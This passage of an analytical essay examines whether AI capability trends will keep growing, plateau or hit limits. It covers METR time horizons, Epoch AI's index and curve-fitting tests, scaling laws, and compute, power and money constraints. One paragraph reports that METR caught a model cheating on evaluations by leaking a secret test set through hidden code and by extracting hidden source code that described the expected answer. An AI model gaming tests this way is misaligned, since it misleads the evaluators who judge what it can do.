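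The other dispute was about reliability. The original post claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because its figures apply to tasks of typical difficulty for their length, while a random task may be much harder. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, so the curve already accounts for the spread in difficulty. The post's author conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method, but not that METR's figures were right. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes.

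Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and agreed that random tasks are the right standard. But his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's and more than ten times the reanalysis's, though the two Bayesian models used much the same data. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make AI models look less reliable than they are.

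They disagree much less about the pace. A constant factor leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, and the reanalysis found that its own tenfold gap shifted most forecasts by only one or two years. Its straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. *BRIDGE* (2026) also found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about six months. It learned the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results on several benchmarks, then used human times to convert difficulty into hours. The agreement on past exponential growth is encouraging, but the difference in pace is substantial. Over three years, doubling every six months means 64-fold growth, while doubling every 4.3 months means about 330-fold.

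### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with far more data and a better theory. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can forecast an epidemic's turning point precisely or with certainty until growth has halted. Predictions are reliable for a short time, but then the possible trajectories diverge extremely fast.

Exponential growth multiplies small errors in the estimated doubling time. METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Even if growth never slows, the fast end gives about 11-fold growth over one year, and the slow end gives about fivefold. Over three years, the two ends give about 1,200-fold and 110-fold. A possible ceiling at an unknown height widens the range of forecasts much further.

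Covid-19 cases could double in three days, while AI time horizons take months to double, so a forecast that holds for a few doublings covers a week or two of an epidemic and a year or more of AI progress. But epidemiologists know why an epidemic's growth must slow, and Castro and colleagues still found that nobody could calculate in advance, with certainty, when it would. Someone who uses METR's chart to forecast a slowdown in AI progress doesn't know what would cause it or at what level progress would stop.

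### How far a curve holds

A forecast can be wrong about the distant future and still be right about most of what its users need to know. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own development. Ord argues that a model of this process may stop matching reality quite soon, but if growth is fast enough, the model may hold over a very large range of capability before then. He considers a growth model successful if it predicts that range better than the alternatives and explains why growth is so fast.

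The same reasoning applies to an ordinary exponential. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours, doubles every four months for two more years and then permanently stops growing. A forecaster who expected the exponential to continue for ten years would be wrong by eight years about when growth stops. But the horizon would still have doubled six times, to about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AI that can do month-long projects would have been helped more by the exponential forecast than by a correct warning that all such curves eventually flatten.

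Ord's point does not imply that the range will be large. If the ceiling were five times the present level, the same horizon would stop at 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the month-long projects would remain beyond it. The calculation from METR's interval could not rule out a ceiling that close, so evidence that growth will go further has to come from later measurements or from knowledge of what drives it.

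## Trend studies tested on later models

A stricter test of a trend is to fit it to early models and check it against later ones. Few series of AI measurements are long enough for this, and the two most used are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. For both, a mid-2024 forecast that growth would continue at its historical pace would have been too low for 2025.

### METR's series and where the line starts

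In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues published METR's first paper in the series, estimating a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the date of the first model in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
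|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the first row relies on their old horizons in both columns.

The doubling times in the three rows get shorter, which suggests that progress sped up. The 89-day figure probably exaggerates this, because a trend line that begins just after 2023, a slow year, has a low starting point. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon on the new suite rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings at about 150 days each. METR also gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

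Two leading models that METR measured soon after the January revision provide a small held-out test. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The next table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025 and extends each trend to those dates.

| | Early February 2026 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
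| Doubling every 131 days | 7.9 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours | 14.4 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

Both measurements are above all three forecasts, and the fastest trend comes closest. For the end of March, the forecast from the trend that had fit six years of data is too low by almost half. But the February result can't show which trend is most accurate, because the interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, includes all three forecasts for that month. The starting point is also uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was twice METR's estimate, which is within the estimate's interval, even the slowest trend would have reached 16 hours by the end of March.

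METR's correction of 3 March 2026 matters less for the trend than for individual models. It lowered the estimates for recent models by at most 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of the three rates.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change more if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler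 could not test for this without more data from METR.

Informed forecasters also underestimated progress early in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, reports that predictions for 2026 made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" for software engineering a month later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's series shows no such slowdown up to the spring of 2026, but one could still come in the predicted period, which runs to the end of 2027.

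### Epoch's test of eight curves

Epoch AI ran a more systematic test in April 2026, using four measures. The first two were its own index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. It built the third from several mathematics tests, ranging from competition problems to the very hard problems in FrontierMath, and scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

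Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One line each for reasoning models and other models | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two joined lines | At most one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
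| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

For the index, Epoch first fitted the curves only to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error on the models that followed. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until no models were left. It scored the predictions at several distances, from the next model to a year ahead, and chose in advance the error over six months as its main result. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast and still allows a fair number of tests.

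Frequent releases can distort such a comparison. If companies start to publish a new model every month instead of every six months, progress can look faster just because there are more small steps to count. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, another kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two turned the records into daily values. The broad conclusions were the same each time. Epoch also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve ranked first.

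On three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

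Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once and then kept a constant pace, while a quadratic or a hyperbola describes progress that keeps speeding up. Their forecasts for 2030 differ greatly, but they nearly coincide over six months, and Epoch's test doesn't settle which is right. The curve that did best in the test also relied on a line fitted to reasoning models, which no forecaster could have drawn in early 2024 because those models didn't exist yet.

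None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study could not have found one. Six of them can't slow down, because Epoch restricted their formulas to a constant or rising pace. The other two, which consist of separate or joined lines, could have had a flatter second line, but on three measures the line for reasoning models was steeper. This is good evidence that progress on those measures had not slowed by early 2026, but it doesn't show how far away a ceiling is. Adding an S-curve would probably not have helped much, because an S-curve barely differs from an exponential over six months unless its ceiling is already close.

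The three accelerating measures also overlap in subject. Epoch AI notes that they consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where companies have deliberately trained their models to improve. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be. It supports the conclusion that AI began improving faster at checkable work in those two fields. No comparable series for legal advice or management goes back to 2023, so we can't tell whether AI also began improving faster at those. METR did find exponential trends when it extended its method to other fields, though the absolute time horizons were very different. Growth is therefore not limited to software, but exponential growth in another field doesn't imply that growth there has accelerated.

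WeirdML V2 complicates the conclusion because it also tests programming. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration elsewhere comes from better use of tools and many attempts, and there is less acceleration when both are limited. People who give an AI agent tools and time still benefit from that gain. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace even if there was one.

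### The slow stretch after GPT-4

Epoch's index contains one clear local plateau. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model in June 2024 scored only 130.0. By September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 in preview, the best score was 135.9.

| Period | Points gained | Points per year | Months per doubling of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – June 2024 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18 |
| June 2024 – September 2024 | 5.9 | 24 | 2.5 |
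| September 2024 – August 2025 | 14.1 | 15 | 3.9 |
| August 2025 – September 2026 | 17 | 16 | 3.8 |

The last column uses Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling. The final row ends with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167 points. The second row covers only three months and one big step, so it isn't good evidence of a pace that could have lasted.

The best score rose by an average of 10 points a year between March 2023 and August 2025, but at only a third of that pace for the first 15 of those 29 months. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which looks for the change of pace directly, dates it to April 2024 and estimates that the index rose about 90% faster afterwards. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

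METR's series is consistent with the second possibility. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 was not a reasoning model, yet its horizon was 2.4 doublings longer than that of GPT-4, released 19 months earlier. That is one doubling about every eight months, close to the seven-month trend. Epoch cautions that reasoning models can't be cleanly separated from others, because developers made several related changes within a few months.

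The stretch looks flatter on METR's new suite than on its old one. METR tested the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 on both. On the old suite, the November version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, 57% longer than the March version's 5.4 minutes. On the new suite, the two versions had horizons of 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough to allow either decent progress between the two versions or none.

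In early 2024, it was hard to tell whether AI had reached a plateau. GPT-4 had been the best model for about a year, and the best systems had hardly improved. Rivals were reaching GPT-4's level without clearly passing it, which could have meant either that AI had hit a ceiling or that they were still catching up. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty different leaders since then.

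A year without a better model was weak evidence of a lasting plateau. If jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 arrive at random, once every 33 months on average, the chance of a year without one is e^(−12/33), or about 70%, even with no change in that average rate.

The observer also had no suitable chart, because METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both first appeared in 2025. Even with today's index, the observer would have had too few points to fit. Epoch began its tests of the index in June 2024 because each curve needs at least four or five data points. An observer who waited until then and drew a line rising 3.4 points a year would have forecast a best score of about 134 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, and the 16-point error corresponds to an 80% horizon about nine times longer than forecast.

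Progress had indeed been slow for 15 months, but the forecast that it would stay slow was badly wrong. The earlier scores showed no sign of the speedup. Predicting it would have required knowing about the training methods that companies were then developing.

### When the tasks run out

The measures themselves can also create a plateau. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called METR's suite "nearly saturated". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so any stronger model should be reported as "at least 16 hours". A chart of such values would be flat even if each model were twice as good as the last.

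An unreliable measure can also hide a real plateau. People follow the record on METR's chart, which can rise but never fall. Suppose that ten models in a row have exactly the same ability and that METR measures each with an independent error of up to a factor of two in either direction. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 70% above the true value, so the record will keep rising for a while after progress has stopped. At recent growth rates, this effect could look like two or three months of progress. It would be smaller in practice because all the models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error, but larger with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

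METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

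The model's estimated horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs. By late June, the 196-day trend from the earlier table reaches 11 hours, and the 89-day trend reaches 28. One treatment of cheating therefore puts the model on the slowest trend, while the others put it far above the fastest. Counting cheating as failure seems reasonable for measuring what useful work the model can do, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

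Part of the difficulty comes from the 50% success level. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered claims that Mythos Preview had broken the chart by noting that plenty of room remains at 80% success and more at 95%. He meant to show that the models are still unreliable, but the point also helps in tracking the trend. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well inside the suite's range. The 80% horizon varies more with the method of analysis, as METR found for Opus 4.6, but unlike the 50% horizon, it can still show a slowdown.

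METR itself has moved to other tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a collection of conceptual arguments for Claude to assess. The results don't add a point to the old chart.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. Comparing the two suites directly would be risky, since even the smaller change in January altered the doubling time. The open-ended tasks show only the beginning of a trend. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that models are gaining this skill late rather than being unable to gain it,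 although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Cyber tasks and other comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also measured time horizons, using its own cybersecurity tasks. It estimates how long a task can be, in expert working time, before models usually fail at it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the doubling time at roughly eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that the newest models were above the institute's earlier trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

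The cyber series is a useful check on METR's because a fault in METR's tasks or human completion times would not affect it. Both series show exponential growth, and in both the newest models did better than the older trend implied. However, an attack on a computer system either works or doesn't, so the cyber tasks, like METR's, are checkable tasks of the kind that companies train on. The cyber series therefore supports the trend for that kind of work but doesn't show whether the trend extends to other kinds.

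Epoch's index, which covers more subjects, stayed closer to its trend in 2026. Marcus observed in May that Mythos Preview, which looked extraordinary on METR's chart, was not far off the index's trend. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. The 2.4-point difference equals half a doubling of the horizon per year, which is too small to count as a new acceleration, especially since the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic's internal index is the outlier, growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

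METR's series shows faster progress than Epoch's index. By the rule of thumb that five index points equal one doubling, the index's 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. METR's figure since 2024 is 89 days. Over two years, that is the difference between about 50-fold and 300-fold growth. Some of the gap may come from METR's starting date, and some from its choice of tasks, because AI has probably improved faster at software engineering than at the average subject in the index. The rule of thumb is also rough, so the real gap may be smaller.

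OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of real work to estimate how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In March 2026, they completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. However, employees may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, and most attempts at the longer tasks still failed.

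## Compute, data, money and new methods

For more than a decade, AI developers have exponentially increased the computing power, or compute, used in their largest training runs and the money spent on it. If we know how capability depends on these inputs, we can investigate what would slow progress, which a chart of past scores can't show.

### Shrinking returns and steady progress

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the models' error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as training compute increased. Such a curve is a scaling law, and a common form is

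L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

where L is the error, C the compute and C₀ a constant. L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Early estimates put α at about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much compute removes 11% of the avoidable error, and removing 11% of the remainder takes ten times as much again. *From AGI to ASI* describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down.

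A scaling law of this kind covers only errors in predicting text. For a broad capability score S, such as Epoch's index, the simplest approximation with shrinking returns is

S = a + b·ln C

where a and b are constants. One more unit of compute adds b/C to the score, so it adds less and less as C grows. But the gain per year is

dS/dt = b·(1/C)·(dC/dt)

which is b times the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, the score rises by the same number of points every year.

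Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at fivefold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* puts it at about fourfold a year over the past decade. The table shows what happens to the score if that growth slows.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly gain in score | Share of the fivefold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.61b | 100% |
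| 4 times | 1.39b | 86% |
| 2 times | 0.69b | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 0.41b | 25% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

If yearly growth in compute fell from fivefold to twofold, yearly progress would fall to 43% of its earlier rate. Users would notice the slowdown, but the score would keep rising without a ceiling. In this formula, the score stops rising only when compute stops growing.

Each step takes much more compute than the last, however. If a developer starts with one unit of compute and increases it fivefold each year, the first year adds 4 units, the second 20 and the third 100, all for the same gain. Progress is therefore steady over time, even though the return on each added unit of compute falls sharply.

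### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* collects several estimates. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and early estimates for language models are similar. A newer estimate covering many benchmarks is about sixfold a year. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year in one analysis and 13 in another, but prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

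Over five years, a threefold improvement each year compounds to 243-fold, and a sixfold improvement to about 7,800-fold. The estimates also describe how much less compute developers need to repeat an old result, and a technique that saves a lot there may save less at the frontier. Most of the improvement came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which gives some reason to expect it to continue, because it doesn't depend on one discovery.

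Effective compute is the product of three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows at least threefold. Together, they increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which *From AGI to ASI* rounds down to ten. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so we can use them to calculate how much of the pace would remain if one factor stopped growing.

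| What keeps growing | Pace left if algorithms improve threefold a year | Pace left if they improve sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat investment | 62% | 71% |
| Hardware and investment, with no better algorithms | 55% | 42% |
| Hardware only | 17% | 13% |

Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which corresponds to the 80% time horizon doubling every 4.3 months. If investment stopped growing and the other figures in the table stayed the same, the doubling time would lengthen to six or seven months. That is close to the trend in METR's first paper, a pace many people called alarmingly fast.

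This is probably too optimistic, because the three factors aren't independent. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. A company that can't afford more chips can't run more experiments, so it would probably find better algorithms more slowly. The size of this effect is one of the main unknowns in any forecast of a slowdown.

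### One method after another

Each constant b applies to one way of using compute, and a developer who finds a better way can make progress even when the old one is too expensive. Pretraining was the main way between 2018 and 2024. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts the growth in pretraining compute at roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* finds that GPT-4.5 did as well as its compute predicted, or better, even though it disappointed users and many people concluded that the scaling law had stopped working. The prediction draws on eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so they differ mostly in compute and little in technique, and their scores show roughly what compute alone achieves.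 Extending that relation to ten times GPT-4's compute gives the expected result for GPT-4.5. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute still brought the usual improvement, but it had become very expensive, and another method offered more for the money.

The other method was reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is part of post-training, the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI explains the economics with round figures. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a ratio that was normal until 2024, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million and tripling post-training costs another $4 million. The new techniques made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. They also allowed a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $20 million plus $2 million could match the performance that had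 previously required $202 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

A bargain like that doesn't last. Let P be the compute for pretraining and R the compute for reinforcement learning, and suppose that tripling either one helps equally:

S = a + b·ln P + b·ln R

If a developer with a fixed budget raises the share spent on R from 1% to 50%, R grows 50-fold, which adds 3.9b to the score, and P shrinks by about half, which subtracts 0.7b. The net gain of 3.2b is as much as two years of fivefold annual growth in pretraining compute would have added. Moving money in either direction from an even split lowers the score, so after that both kinds of compute can grow only as fast as the budget. Some of the acceleration that Epoch measured from 2024 may therefore be a one-off gain from reallocating the same compute.

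A third method is to let the model use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for a longer answer every time someone asks a question. This limits the method to questions whose answers are worth the price, although the price is falling quickly. *From AGI to ASI* treats a fourfold annual fall in the cost of a fixed workload as conservative. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

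Running many AI agents in parallel is an extension of the same idea. If one agent solves a problem with probability p, and k agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a hundred agents have only a one-in-10,000 chance, so parallel attempts help mostly with problems that a single agent can almost solve. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds from experiments with cooperating agents that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may even saturate, though he admits that the data are thin. The article's introduction mentions that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution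 of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which suggests that the limit can be quite high in mathematics.

Each method probably follows its own S-curve. The next table adds up three imaginary curves, which can each contribute at most 30 points and reach their inflection points in years 2, 5 and 8.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Total without the third | Total with all three |
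|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| 11 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 88.5 |

Between years 5 and 8, the first method adds just over one point, but the total rises by 28.5, the same as in the previous three years. People who study only the first method would correctly report that it had plateaued. Without the third method, the total would gain 15 points in that period and only 1.4 in the next. If the third method arrived three years late, growth would slow to about 3 points a year in year 8, compared with nearly 10 in the years of steady growth, and then recover. This local plateau could easily look permanent on a chart drawn in year 8.

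In year 5, the totals with and without the third method differ by only 1.4 points out of 45. It is almost impossible to tell from the scores whether a replacement is coming, even though that will determine how they change over the next six years.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the series, a million times as many as GPT-2. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and the press announced that scaling was dead. According to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, people in Washington quickly decided that the model was a failure and that capabilities wouldn't improve much more.

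According to Epoch AI, the smaller run made sense in 2025 because OpenAI could improve its models far more cheaply through post-training, but had not yet learned to do this at GPT-4.5's size. A larger model would have taken more time and compute to run through practice tasks, and would have needed more experiments and more good post-training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw this as a disaster, because its big pretrained model couldn't match a smaller competitor. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

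Total research spending was still growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute for research and development, including experiments, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. These figures rely on media reports and projections and are quite uncertain, but they suggest that OpenAI had not given up on compute.

GPT-5 was also less unusual than it seemed, because most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but those didn't clearly beat the best ones. In the simple formula, threefold growth over the whole period gives a gain of 1.1b, while fivefold growth every year would have given 4.0b. Epoch's index still rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most of the gain must have come from better methods.

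The size of one training run is therefore poor evidence of a limit. GPT-5 would have been better evidence if OpenAI had trained a much larger model with the new methods and seen no improvement. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of data and training tasks might be harder to overcome than it thought. It also noted that "training compute" is becoming harder to define. If a large model generates the training material for a small one, it's unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total.

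### When the limits would bind

The AI100 panel, as Constantin summarises it, warns first of a shortage of new, high-quality data. A common rule of thumb is to increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so the data needed grows with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires 2.2 times as much text each year, and the amount people write doesn't grow nearly that fast. This limit already matters for pretraining on human writing, and even finding ten times as much usable text would postpone the shortage by less than three years.

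Reinforcement learning eases the data shortage, because a model produces new data each time it attempts a task. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training on such data, from simulations and from the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. That depends on a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can check a program or a proof, but a developer who generates a thousand business strategies has no reliable way to tell which are good. Suitable tasks are then the scarce resource. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* mentions one response from the start-up Mechanize, "replication training", which would give models thousands of varied practice tasks, such as recreating existing software.

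How much further reinforcement learning compute can grow depends on its share of the training budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that such growth could not last much more than a year. After parity, another tenfold increase would multiply the whole budget by about five and a half, which would take roughly a year at recent rates of growth instead of four months.

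On that schedule, the limit should have started to take effect by late 2026. But GPT-6 Astra's score, published that September, showed no slowdown from the index's pace of about 14 points a year since late 2024. Developers may have scaled reinforcement learning more slowly than the estimate allowed, or other improvements may have made up the difference, but we can't tell which from the index.

The supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow more than how large they can get. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A single training run can grow faster than the stock only by taking a larger share of it. If the largest run used a tenth of all AI chips, and runs grew fivefold a year without getting longer, the largest would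 need every AI chip in the world after five and a half years. After that, it could grow only 3.3-fold a year, which in the simple formula still gives 74% of the pace that fivefold growth gives.

A company can run out of chips at a single site much sooner. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any one OpenAI cluster could provide, according to remarks in *GPT 4.5* by Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect. OpenAI spread the training over several clusters. He expected the next tenfold increase to depend on fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when some machines fail.

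A memory shortage could limit the supply of AI chips. Each chip needs very fast memory, which only a few companies make, and reasoning models need a lot of it because they have to keep their working data available throughout a long answer. New memory factories take years to build, so a shortage could slow progress for a while. Manufacturers can eventually build enough of them, though, which makes a local plateau more likely than a ceiling.

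A rough projection shows when electric power and money would become a problem. It assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and that each year hardware does 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and 1.4 times as much per unit of energy as the year before. The cost column starts from xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The power column starts from a rough assumption of about 20 megawatts for GPT-4 in 2022.

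| Year | Cost of the largest run | Power it would draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.3 billion | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 2028 | $9.5 billion | 11 gigawatts |
| 2030 | $67 billion | 89 gigawatts |
| 2032 | $480 billion | 720 gigawatts |

The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. A run that draws 11 gigawatts would be an enormous project, one that draws 89 would take nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, and the figure in the last row is unrealistic. Fourfold growth therefore probably has to end around 2030. The exact starting values hardly matter, since halving the first run's power would move the dates by only about eight months. *From AGI to ASI* reaches a similar judgement from the trends, which is that the present pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but the current approach might equally well reach its natural limits by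 then.

Developers can work within a limited electricity supply by training for longer and by using several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning suits the use of several sites because much of it consists of separate attempts at tasks, which can run in different places. Local opposition makes expansion harder. In November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports. Companies can build elsewhere, including abroad, but moving a project takes time.

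Developers may run short of money before they run short of power, because they pay for more than the final training run. OpenAI spent $9 billion on research compute in 2025, about 18 times the cost of training Grok 4. If a company's research spending stayed at 18 times the cost of the largest run, it would reach $170 billion in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2030. OpenAI's spending grew 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, more slowly than the projected 2.7-fold a year, so the multiple may well shrink. Developers would then do fewer experiments for each training run, and algorithms might improve more slowly.

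Investors have so far been willing to pay. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, selling 1% of the company would raise $14 billion, more than the largest run in the table would cost in 2028. But a valuation can fall within weeks, and the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" and that its effects don't yet show up in companies' returns. Funding could become a constraint with less warning than any of the other limits. It is also the most reversible limit, because a company that stops buying chips after a crash keeps its existing chips and algorithms and can resume buying when investors return.

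### Does a rising price mean a plateau?

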